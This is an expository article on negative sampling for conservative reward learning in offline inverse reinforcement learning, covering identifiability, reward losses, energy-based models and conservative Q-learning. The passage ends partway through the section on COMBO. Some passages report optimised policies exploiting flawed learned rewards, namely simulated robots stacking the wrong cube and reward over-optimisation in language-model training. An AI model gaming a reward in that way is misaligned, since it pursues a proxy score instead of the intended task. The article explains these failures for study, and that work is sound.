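# Negative sampling for conservative reward learning in offline inverse reinforcement learning

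## Why demonstrations leave the reward undetermined elsewhere

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert, such as a driver or a physician. A reward function gives a numerical score to each situation and action, and IRL looks for one under which the expert's behaviour would be a good choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In offline IRL, the algorithm has only a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives clinical decisions and autonomous driving as settings where safety forbids trial and error.

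Negative sampling is one way to train the reward under this restriction. The algorithm generates examples that should score low and trains the reward on them together with the expert's behaviour, which should score high. These examples are necessary because demonstrations constrain the reward, at best, only where the expert went, and a policy trained on that reward may go elsewhere.

### The setting

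A Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, consists of states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$.

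The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

A policy's return equals the average reward under $\rho^\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$, so it depends on the reward only at the pairs the policy visits. A distribution's support is the set of pairs to which it gives positive probability.

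Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, writes the offline dataset as a list of triples $(s,a,s')$, each containing a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. The dataset contains no rewards, which makes the problem an inverse one. *CLARE*, an offline IRL method by Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), divides the data into expert data, which are the demonstrations to be explained, and diverse data, which are transitions logged under some other policy and are often of lower or mixed quality. The diverse data record where actions lead in a larger part of the state space, but not whether those actions were good.

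### The maximum-entropy objective

Most of the methods in this field descend from maximum-entropy IRL. In the notation of Yue and colleagues its objective is

$$\min_{r}\;\Big(\max_{\pi}\;\alpha H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}}[r(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{E}}[r(s,a)]+\psi(r).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{E}}[r]$ is the average reward on the expert's behaviour. It has a minus sign, so minimising over $r$ raises it. The term $\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}}[r]$ is the average reward of another policy, which the inner maximum sets to the best policy for the current reward. Minimising over $r$ lowers this term. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how much it randomises, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. With the entropy bonus, the best policy is a softmax, which takes better actions exponentially more often but gives every action some probability, so the model can allow for an expert who is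 not perfectly consistent. The last term, $\psi(r)$, is a regulariser that penalises extreme rewards. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, include one because a flexible reward class easily overfits a finite set of demonstrations.

The algorithm can estimate the expert term by averaging over the demonstrations. The rival's term is harder to estimate because it requires samples of behaviour that is not the expert's. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how classical algorithms obtain these samples with two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the reward to separate the learner's trajectories from the expert's, and the inner loop runs reinforcement learning on that reward to produce the next batch of trajectories. The inner loop acts in the real environment, which an offline learner may not do. Diverse logged data are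 not a direct substitute because they come from whatever policy generated the log, whereas the objective requires the policy that is best under the current reward.

The same term appears in a different form in *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), where the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward (the paper uses costs, which are negative rewards). The hard part is the normalising constant, a sum over all possible trajectories, including those nobody demonstrated. Finn, Levine and Abbeel estimated it from "background samples". When a small batch of these samples did not include the demonstrations, the objective often became unbounded, because the estimate of the constant then contained too little to limit the demonstrations' reward.

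### Rewards that fit equally well

Even with perfect knowledge of the environment, behaviour does not single out one reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) begins with the bluntest case: a constant reward makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate a classical formula that generates all the compatible rewards. For tasks of fixed length, with $h$ counting the time steps, it reads

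$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a\right]-A_h(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s\}.$$

Here $V$ can be any bounded function of the state. Its terms shift reward from one step to the next and cancel along a trajectory. $A$ can be any bounded nonnegative function, and it penalizes the actions the expert avoids. Setting both to zero gives the zero reward. Setting $V$ to zero and $A$ to one gives a reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other, an example that Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) mention in a footnote in *Offline Inverse RL*.

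The entropy bonus rules out the zero reward, since the best policy for it would act uniformly at random, but many other solutions remain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that one is $r(s,a)=\log\pi^E(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. This reward only restates the expert's behaviour, without adding information about its purpose.

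Much of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) stresses that if the reward is used only to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, any reward with the same optimal policies will do. But the formula above requires the expert's action in every state and the transition probabilities everywhere, and a dataset provides neither outside its support.

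### A corridor with an unvisited end

An agent moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right. It can step left or right, a step into an end wall leaves it where it is, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Every demonstration starts in cell 3, walks right to cell 6 and stays there. A family of rewards gives 1 for each time step in cell 6, $x$ for each time step in cell 0, and 0 elsewhere. These rewards agree on every demonstrated state whatever the value of $x$, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish them.

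From cell 3, walking right earns $0.9^3/(1-0.9)=7.29$, and walking left earns $7.29x$. An optimised policy goes right when $x=0$, as the expert does, but when $x=2$ it goes left and stays at the opposite end of the corridor.

Someone who knew the layout could reject $x=2$, because it would mean the expert chose a return of 7.29 when 14.58 was available. An offline learner with only these demonstrations cannot reject it, because no logged transition shows what a left step from cell 3 does. If a wall stood there, $x=2$ would be consistent with everything the expert did. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the data cover the whole space, no number of samples is enough to learn the set of compatible rewards, because compatibility depends on transitions that never occur in the data.

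Knowing the layout narrows $x$ only to values up to 1, all of which leave the expert's walk optimal from cell 3. Suppose the agent instead starts in cell 1. Going left then yields $9x$ and going right yields 5.90, so the policy goes left whenever $x$ exceeds about 0.66. The rewards with $x=0$ and $x=0.9$ both fully explain the demonstrations, but their optimal policies from cell 1 lead to opposite ends. Skalse and colleagues show that this is typical of data from an optimal expert. In states the expert never visits, the reward is effectively unconstrained, except that it must not make leaving the expert's path attractive. They let the reward depend on the whole transition, which removes even the ceiling of 1, because the reward in cell 0 can then be any amount if the step from cell 3 into cell 2 carries a large enough penalty.

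The maximum-entropy model assumes an expert who occasionally takes every action, so enough data would eventually reach cell 0. Skalse and colleagues confirm that in the limit of infinite data, such an expert leaves only unreachable transitions unconstrained, apart from the kind of reshuffling that $V$ performs above. But real datasets are finite, and an action with a probability of one in a million will be missing from nearly all of them.

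Online IRL would correct $x=2$ on its own. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the policy optimised for that reward walks left and spends 72.9% of its discounted time in cell 0, where the expert spends none. The rival's term in the objective then lowers $x$ until walking left no longer gives a higher return. This correction doesn't happen offline, because the agent never walks left.

### From a rare overestimate to typical behaviour

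A reward network fills in $x$ by computing a score for cell 0 from the same weights that fit cells 3 to 6, so the score depends on which pattern those weights encode. "Far to the right" and "far from the start" fit the demonstrations equally well, but the latter gives cell 0 the same score as cell 6. Reward extrapolation error is the error of a learned reward on states and actions that its training data do not cover. Yue and colleagues attribute it to the partial coverage of the demonstrations combined with the flexibility of the network, and add that the absence of any reward signal and the ambiguity described above make it worse. Value estimates in offline reinforcement learning have a similar weakness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that predictions for actions outside the dataset can be unrealistically high because no data exist to correct them.

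An error in a remote corner of the state space would matter little if policies seldom went there. Optimisation removes that comfort. Suppose an optimiser maximises expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another) between the new policy and a starting policy $\pi_0$. The solution reweights whole trajectories $\tau$ by their exponentiated reward:

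$$\pi(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose 1% of trajectories receive a mistaken bonus of $5\lambda$ and all the others are scored equally. After optimisation, these trajectories make up $0.01e^{5}/(0.01e^{5}+0.99)$, or about 60%, of the policy's behaviour. With a bonus of $10\lambda$, they make up 99.6%. A reward can be correct on 99% of the behaviour its designer inspects and still produce a policy that misbehaves nearly all the time.

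*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on simulated robots by training policies against Robometer, a model that scores a robot's performance from camera images. One task was to place a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube lay nearby. In one arrangement of the cubes, Robometer scored the starting policy's wrong-cube stacks higher on average (0.67) than its correct stacks (0.55). Training against Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of trials, while the same training on the simulator's own success signal eliminated them.

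Training can reinforce an over-scored behaviour even when the correct one scores higher. On a second task, opening a named drawer, wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.61 on average, successes 0.64, and all attempts 0.32. Training raised the rate of successes by 10.2 percentage points and of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, because both scored far above the fumbled attempts they replaced. Robometer is not an IRL reward, and Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation, since training also creates behaviour the starting policy never showed. But the mechanism requires only a learned score and an optimiser. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in language-model training to the same shift, in which the reward model learns from one policy's outputs and then scores a policy that moves steadily away from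 them.

Errors in the other direction do much less harm. Zhao and colleagues give two conditions under which it is safe to plan with a learned reward $\hat r$ in place of the true reward $r$: the two assign nearly the same value to one near-optimal policy $\pi$, and $\hat r$ nowhere exceeds $r$. The reasoning is short. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the return of $\pi$ under $r$, let $\epsilon$ bound the difference in value on $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be optimal for $\hat r$. Then

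$$J_r(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\hat r}(\pi)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi)-\epsilon.$$

The first step uses the fact that $\hat r$ never overestimates, the second that $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$, and the third that $\hat r$ is accurate on $\pi$. The chain holds however far $\hat r$ falls below the true reward elsewhere. This is the argument for a conservative reward, one that stays low wherever there is no evidence in the data that behaviour is good. The drawback is that absence from a small dataset is weak evidence that behaviour is bad. Ho and Ermon note that matching a finite sample exactly would force the policy to avoid every unseen state-action pair "simply due to lack of data".

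### Where negatives can come from

The training loss needs examples away from the demonstrations to keep the reward low there, and an offline algorithm has to generate them. Finn and colleagues report that some earlier methods drew background samples uniformly, while others drew them from near the demonstrations. Their own method drew samples by running the current policy on the physical system, which concentrated them where the current reward was high.

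Offline methods draw negatives from three main sources. Perturbed data are demonstrated states or actions altered by noise or some other change, so they stay close to the expert's path. Model rollouts are trajectories that the current policy produces inside a dynamics model, a network trained on the logged transitions to predict the next state. They replace running the policy in the real environment, which the offline setting doesn't allow. Policy samples are actions drawn from the current policy at logged states, so the algorithm need not predict where those actions lead. In all three cases, the low score given to the samples is an assumption built into the loss, since no expert has judged them.

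## How negative samples shape a reward network

Methods that train on negatives differ mainly in where the negatives come from, and most of their losses share one form. Write $x$ for a state-action pair, $\rho^E(x)$ for its frequency in the expert data, and $\nu(x)$ for its frequency among the negatives. The loss is

$$L(r)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[r(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho^E}[r(x)]+\psi(r).$$

The loss above is the maximum-entropy objective, including the regulariser $\psi$, when the algorithm holds the policy fixed and the negatives represent the rival policy's behaviour. In *CLARE*, Yue and colleagues take the negatives from model rollouts and add a term that gives each logged pair its own weight. Setting all those weights to zero recovers this loss.

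### Why the loss needs a penalty

The first two terms combine into one sum, $\sum_x r(x)\,(\nu(x)-\rho^E(x))$, which scales in proportion to the reward. So if some reward makes the sum negative, scaling that reward up makes the sum as negative as one likes. Such a reward exists whenever the two distributions differ. One example assigns 1 to every pair that is more frequent in the expert data than among the negatives, and 0 to the rest. Without a penalty, training would therefore increase the rewards without bound.

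Ho and Ermon show that when $\psi$ is constant and the policy can respond to the rewards, the rewards act as Lagrange multipliers, which are variables that adjust until a constraint holds. Here the constraint is that the policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. A policy can meet this constraint by changing its behaviour, but a fixed batch of negatives can't change, so the multipliers keep growing.

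A penalty can also determine which reward is learned. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019), which analyses imitation in linear systems with quadratic costs, points out that a strongly convex regulariser (one that curves upward at least as fast as some parabola) makes the solution unique. It resolves the ambiguity between rewards that fit equally well by favouring small ones, without adding any information about the expert.

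### Four states

In a finite space, take the penalty to be half the squared reward, summed over all states: $\psi(r)=\tfrac12\sum_x r(x)^2$. The loss then splits into a separate problem for each $x$, which is to minimise $r(x)(\nu(x)-\rho^E(x))+\tfrac12 r(x)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r^*(x)=\rho^E(x)-\nu(x).$$

The reward equals the expert's frequency minus the negatives' frequency. Making the penalty $c$ times as strong would divide every reward by $c$ without changing their ranking.

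Suppose there are four states, A, B, C and D, and actions don't matter. The expert spends half its time in A and half in B. The sampler draws a fifth of its negatives from B, the rest from C, and none from D.

| State | Expert frequency | Negative frequency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D scores 0.8 higher than C only because no negative sample landed there, although the expert visited neither. A policy choosing between them will go to D, even if C is a harmless detour and D is a cliff. The penalty leaves a reward at zero when the data don't move it, and whether zero is a low score depends on the rewards of the other states. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical version of this problem. Many imitation methods implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. If the rewards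 during the episode are mostly negative, the agent gains by ending it early, and if they are mostly positive, it gains by staying alive, whatever the expert was trying to do.

The expert visits A and B equally often, but B's reward is lower because some negatives landed on B. A policy optimised for this reward would prefer A, even though the expert showed no such preference. If the sampler had put 60% of its negatives on B, B's reward would be −0.1, below that of the unexplored D.

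How much these negatives matter depends on the kind of penalty. Yue and colleagues mention restricting the reward to a fixed range instead. With a range of −1 to 1, the loss is lowest when rewards are at the ends of the range, with A and B at 1 and C at −1. Negatives on B don't lower its reward as long as they are rarer than the expert's visits, but once they are more frequent, its reward drops straight to −1. D's reward doesn't affect the loss, so it can take any value in the range.

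### Training a classifier instead

Many implementations train a classifier to tell expert data from negatives and read the reward off its output. The classifier's probability that $x$ came from the expert is $\sigma(r(x))=1/(1+e^{-r(x)})$, and its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[\log\sigma(r(x))]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\log(1-\sigma(r(x)))].$$

This is the common loss with a particular regulariser. Since $-\log\sigma(r)=\log(1+e^{r})-r$ and $-\log(1-\sigma(r))=r+\log(1+e^{-r})$, the loss equals $\mathbb{E}_\nu[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[r]$ plus

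$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[\log(1+e^{r})]+\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\log(1+e^{-r})].$$

The regulariser penalises very high rewards on expert data and very low ones on negatives. At the optimum, $\sigma(r(x))=\rho^E(x)/(\rho^E(x)+\nu(x))$, which gives

$$r^*(x)=\log\frac{\rho^E(x)}{\nu(x)}.$$

In the four-state example, the reward at B is $\log 2.5$, about 0.92. The reward is plus infinity at A and minus infinity at C, because only one of the two distributions reaches each of these states. At D the ratio is zero over zero, so the reward is undefined.

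A log ratio can also give rare behaviour a large reward when a difference would give it almost none. Suppose emergency braking makes up 0.1% of an expert driver's behaviour and 0.01% of the negatives. The difference is 0.0009, which is tiny compared with the rewards for ordinary driving. The log ratio is 2.3, because emergency braking is ten times as common in the expert's behaviour as in the negatives.

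*OLLIE* (Yue, Hua and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier because estimating the two densities separately and dividing them accumulates errors in high-dimensional spaces. It compares the expert data with the union of all the offline data, including the expert's, so the denominator is positive wherever the expert went. This limits the reward. If the demonstrations make up a tenth of the union, the ratio cannot exceed 10 and the reward cannot exceed 2.3. Every demonstration also counts as a negative, which lowers the reward but does not make it negative on behaviour that only the expert shows. The technique is still in use in *DexDICE* (2026), which trains one such classifier for each of its two experts against a shared background distribution.

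Al-Hafez and colleagues keep the reward finite by another route. They average a squared penalty over equal shares of expert and policy samples, which gives

$$r^*(x)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho^E(x)-\nu(x)}{\rho^E(x)+\nu(x)},$$

a number that always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Training then amounts to ordinary regression, with a target of $1/c$ for each expert sample and $-1/c$ for each negative. It matters that the penalty covers both kinds of sample. If it covered only expert data, nothing would stop the reward at C from falling forever. Al-Hafez and colleagues report that an expert-only penalty made an earlier method, IQ-Learn, unstable in continuous action spaces, and that its implementation penalised both.

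| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, summed over all states | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Reward restricted to −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | anything in range |
| Logistic classifier | $+\infty$ | 0.92 | $-\infty$ | undefined |
| Squared penalty, averaged over samples ($c=1$) | 1 | 0.43 | −1 | anything |

All these rewards depend on the negatives as well as on the expert. If the algorithm can compute the density $\nu(x)$ of its own sampler, it can remove that dependence. Statisticians call the underlying method noise-contrastive estimation. As *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) explains, a classifier that separates data from noise learns the ratio of their densities, so a known noise density makes the data density recoverable. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse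 Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, build the sampler's density into the classifier:

$$D(x)=\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\nu(x)}.$$

(They write it for whole trajectories and keep the normalising constant separate.) The best reward is now $\log\rho^E(x)$, whatever the sampler. At B this gives $\log 0.5$, and negatives sampled there no longer lower it. But the correction needs negatives wherever the expert goes. At A, where $\nu$ is zero, the classifier outputs 1 for every reward, so its output can't help identify the right one.

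### What a network does away from the samples

The four-state solution gives each state its own reward. A neural network shares weights across inputs, so lowering the reward at one negative also lowers it at similar inputs. Negative sampling depends on this spread in a continuous space, where a sampler almost never produces the same point twice. However, the spread also means that a badly placed negative lowers the reward for good behaviour nearby.

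The penalty also changes, because no algorithm can sum squared rewards over a continuous space. Training instead averages them over sampled points. D then drops out of the loss, so the zero in the table no longer applies. Al-Hafez and colleagues note in a proof that the reward "can be arbitrarily defined" outside the support of both distributions. In practice, the network extrapolates a value there.

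*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the predictions of ReLU networks quickly become straight lines along any direction from the origin once they leave the range of the training data. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Straight-line fits explained more than 99% of the variation in these predictions, and the paper proves the effect for very wide two-layer networks. Smoother units don't necessarily prevent it. A GELU unit flattens out on one side and keeps growing on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of such units diverged on both sides.

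A reward network that extrapolates linearly can assign much higher rewards outside its training data than it gives the expert. If negatives at position 1 on a road have a target of −1 and expert data at position 2 has a target of 1, a straight line through both gives position 5 a reward of 7. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found a similar effect in value estimates. The actions in its datasets had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8, but a policy that maximised the learned values almost always chose actions at the limit of the permitted range. An upward slope in a single action dimension can be enough to cause this.

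Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more reassuring pattern for high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. Across eight datasets and three loss functions, as inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards a constant, usually close to the best single prediction a network could make without using its input. For a reward trained towards 1 on expert data and −1 on equally many negatives, that constant is 0, so D would again score higher than C. Giving the negatives three times the weight lowers the constant to −0.5, which makes the reward more conservative on unfamiliar inputs. But the constant is still an average of the expert and negative targets, so it stays above C's training target of −1.

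Kang and colleagues used the same idea to make image classifiers cautious. They trained networks to predict a payoff of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess has a negative average payoff, so a network that reverts to predicting averages will abstain. Kang and colleagues did not test rewards inferred from demonstrations. They also found exceptions to this behaviour, including on adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Optimising a policy against a reward network involves a similar search for high scores, so it may find the exceptions.

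Neither pattern clearly covers the usual robot benchmarks, whose inputs are larger than a toy problem's but much smaller than an image. For example, the humanoid in Al-Hafez and colleagues' experiments has 32 state variables and 10 actions. Relying on a network to score unsampled states low on its own would therefore be unwise.

### Reward as negative energy

So far the negatives' distribution has been arbitrary. Energy-based models suggest a particular choice. Such a model assigns each input an energy $E(x)$ and gives it a probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so that low energy means high probability. In Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, rewards enter with the opposite sign to energies, and inverse reinforcement learning is one example of the framework. With $r=-E$, the model is

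$$p_r(x)=\frac{e^{r(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}e^{r(x')}.$$

To fit it, one raises the log-probability of the expert data, $r(x)-\log Z$. The gradient of $\log Z$ with respect to the network's weights is the average gradient of the reward under the model itself, and therefore

$$\nabla\log p_r(x)=\nabla r(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_r}[\nabla r(x')].$$

Each step uses the common loss without the penalty. It raises the reward on an expert sample and lowers it on negative samples from the model $p_r$, which are redrawn as the reward changes.

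With the rewards in the first table, the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.37, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.22. D will receive more than twice as many of the next negatives as C because its reward is higher. The gradient for each state is the expert's frequency minus the model's: 0.13 for A, 0.20 for B, −0.10 for C and −0.22 for D. The reward for D, the unexplored state, therefore falls fastest, and B's reward catches up with A's. Two thirds of these negatives fall on the demonstrated states, A and B. This does no harm, because the expert term outweighs them until the model's frequencies match the expert's, when A and B have equal rewards. The earlier deduction at B came from a sampler unrelated to the model.

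Negative samples are hard to draw. Finn and colleagues identify maximum-entropy IRL as an energy-based model over whole trajectories, where $Z$ is the normalising constant that guided cost learning estimated from background samples. Early applications computed $Z$ exactly, which is feasible only in small, discrete environments with known dynamics. Markov chain samplers can take arbitrarily long to move between separate regions of high probability. Finn and colleagues also warn that if an approximate sampler misses a region, training may wrongly leave that region's energy low, which means its reward stays high.

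Contrastive divergence is a cheaper approximation. It starts each chain at a real data point and runs it for only a few steps. One common chain, Langevin sampling, climbs the reward while adding random noise $z_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x r(x_t)+\epsilon z_t.$$

*Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025) describes the gradients from short MCMC chains as biased, because the chains do not reach the model's true distribution. Short chains produce negative samples close to the data, where the reward is slightly too high, and rarely reach distant regions that the reward also overestimates.

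*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) applies a related method to language models. It picks a negative at random from a set of candidate answers to a prompt, favouring those with high estimated reward. This selects "hard" negatives, which the current model is most likely to confuse with good answers, and needs only one sampling step. However, the method can only pick negatives that are already in the candidate set.

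### One number for plausibility and quality

Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, apply this reading to a neighbouring problem. Conservative objective models learn to score designs, such as drug molecules, from a fixed set of designs $x$ with measured scores $y$, and then search for better ones. To prevent the search from exploiting errors, training lowers the predicted score $f$ on designs $x'$ that gradient ascent reaches from real ones. In the version Beckham and Pal analyse, training maximises

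$$-\tfrac12\,(y-f(x))^2+\alpha\,[\,f(x)-f(x')\,].$$

The squared error trains $f$ to predict quality. Beckham and Pal show that the bracket has the form of contrastive divergence with $f$ as negative energy, so it trains the same $f$ to measure how plausible a design is, meaning how likely it is to occur in the data. The weight $\alpha$ balances these two objectives. Unlike the sampling in a standard energy model, gradient ascent adds no noise, so it converges on peaks of the distribution instead of sampling from all of it. Beckham and Pal replace it with Langevin sampling.

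Beckham and Pal then tested whether one network could learn both quality and validity. Their data lay on a two-dimensional spiral, with quality rising towards the centre. The centre was not on the spiral, so the best valid designs were on its innermost part. With $\alpha=0$, the network learned only quality and its gradients led to the empty centre. With $\alpha=50$, they led to points on the spiral, largely regardless of quality. None of the other values of $\alpha$ they tried produced samples both on the spiral and near its centre.

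Using two separate networks solved the problem. One modelled the data distribution $p(x)$ and the other predicted quality $f(x)$, and the sampler drew from a density proportional to $p(x)\,e^{w f(x)}$, where $w$ sets the weight on quality. At modest values of $w$, most samples lay on the innermost part of the spiral. Beckham and Pal judged this from plots of a toy problem and a network with one hidden layer. A larger network might do both jobs better, but some of the conflict doesn't depend on size, because at the centre of the spiral the same output would have to be high to reflect quality and low to reflect plausibility.

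Offline IRL has no measured scores, so the common loss only compares expert data with negatives, and a state-action pair's quality has to be judged by how typical it is of the expert. Diverse data bring back the conflict between familiarity and quality. *CLARE*'s extra term can raise the reward on logged pairs where the dynamics model is reliable, even if they come from a poor policy. This keeps the learned policy close to familiar data, but it also gives familiar bad behaviour some of the reward meant for good behaviour. Applying Beckham and Pal's remedy here would mean using the reward only for the expert's preferences and scoring familiarity separately, with its own weight.

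## The comparison with conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) applies the same push and pull to estimates of long-term value instead of rewards. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where every logged transition includes its reward and the aim is a good policy. CQL learns a Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$.

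Q-values have to agree with one another. By the Bellman equation, the value of a pair equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. Training turns this into a regression, with the target

$$y=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q^{k}(s',a')\big],$$

where $\hat Q^k$ is the current estimate. The difficulty lies in $a'$, because the policy chooses it and the data may not contain it. If the network overestimates $a'$, the error enters the target, and the policy learns to prefer that action.

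### The CQL loss

CQL adds two opposed terms to the regression:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The first term lowers Q on actions from a sampling distribution $\mu(a\mid s)$, at states from the dataset $D$. The second raises Q on the logged actions. The last is the Bellman error, which ties Q to the observed rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the other two against it. If Q is a table with a separate entry for each pair, the minimum is

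$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, the one that generated the log.

Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy takes action 1 90% of the time and action 2 the other 10%, while the new policy takes each half the time. Let $\mu$ equal the new policy and $\alpha=1$. CQL then raises the value of action 1 by 0.44 and lowers the value of action 2 by 4. The new policy's average value falls by 1.78, while the behaviour policy's average stays the same. Without the push-up term, the two action values would fall by 0.56 and 5, and the new policy's average would fall by 2.78.

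In practice Kumar and colleagues let $\mu$ be the distribution that makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for entropy. The solution is $\mu\propto e^{Q}$, so the negatives follow the current Q-values just as an energy-based model's negatives follow the current reward. The two opposed terms become

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the negative log-probability of the logged action under a softmax policy built from Q. CQL's penalty is therefore an imitation loss added to value learning. This explains much about the IRL method described below, which builds on the penalty.

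### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the push-down term alone, Q is a lower bound on the true value of every action at every logged state. When the push-up term is added, the bound holds only for the policy's average value at each logged state, and it requires $\mu=\pi$. Q may then overestimate the value of individual actions, as it can for action 1 in the example.

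The bound holds with high probability, and only if the weight $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error. When the policy and the Q-function improve together, the policy must also change slowly. The proofs cover tables, linear functions and networks that behave almost linearly during training, but not deep networks in general. The push-up distribution must be the behaviour policy, since no other choice guarantees the bound for every policy. Reward learning breaks this last condition whenever the dataset includes diverse data, because it pushes up on the expert's behaviour rather than on the whole log.

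The analysis also assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability. If an action never occurs at a logged state, the formula divides by zero. No squared-error term counteracts the push-down term for that table entry, so the entry decreases without bound. The theorems therefore describe rare actions better than absent ones, although absent actions were the original concern. They also don't cover states outside the log.

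Experiments with neural networks support the bound. On three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, CQL underestimated its policy's true return by 7 to 43, and the version without the push-up term underestimated it by 23 to 157. A common alternative, taking the lowest prediction from 20 separately trained Q-functions, overestimated it by about 2,500 to 885,000.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the learned values of logged actions with those of uniformly random ones. On Hopper data from an expert, a method that only constrained the policy came to assign higher values to the best random actions than to the logged ones, and the gap grew during training. CQL generally kept the values of the best random actions below those of the logged ones. This is direct evidence that sampled negatives can correct bad extrapolation, at least for actions at states in the data.

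### COMBO

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, extend the penalty to unfamiliar states. They draw the negatives from model rollouts of the current policy, which start at logged states and run for between 1 and 25 steps. The loss is

$$\min_Q\;\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d_f}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The push-down distribution $\rho$ now describes the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model. The Bellman error uses a mixture $d_f$, with a fraction $f$ of logged transitions and the rest from rollouts, for which the model predicts rewards as well as next states. Writing $d$ for the frequency of a pair in the log, the solution for a table is

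$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a)=y-\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}.$$

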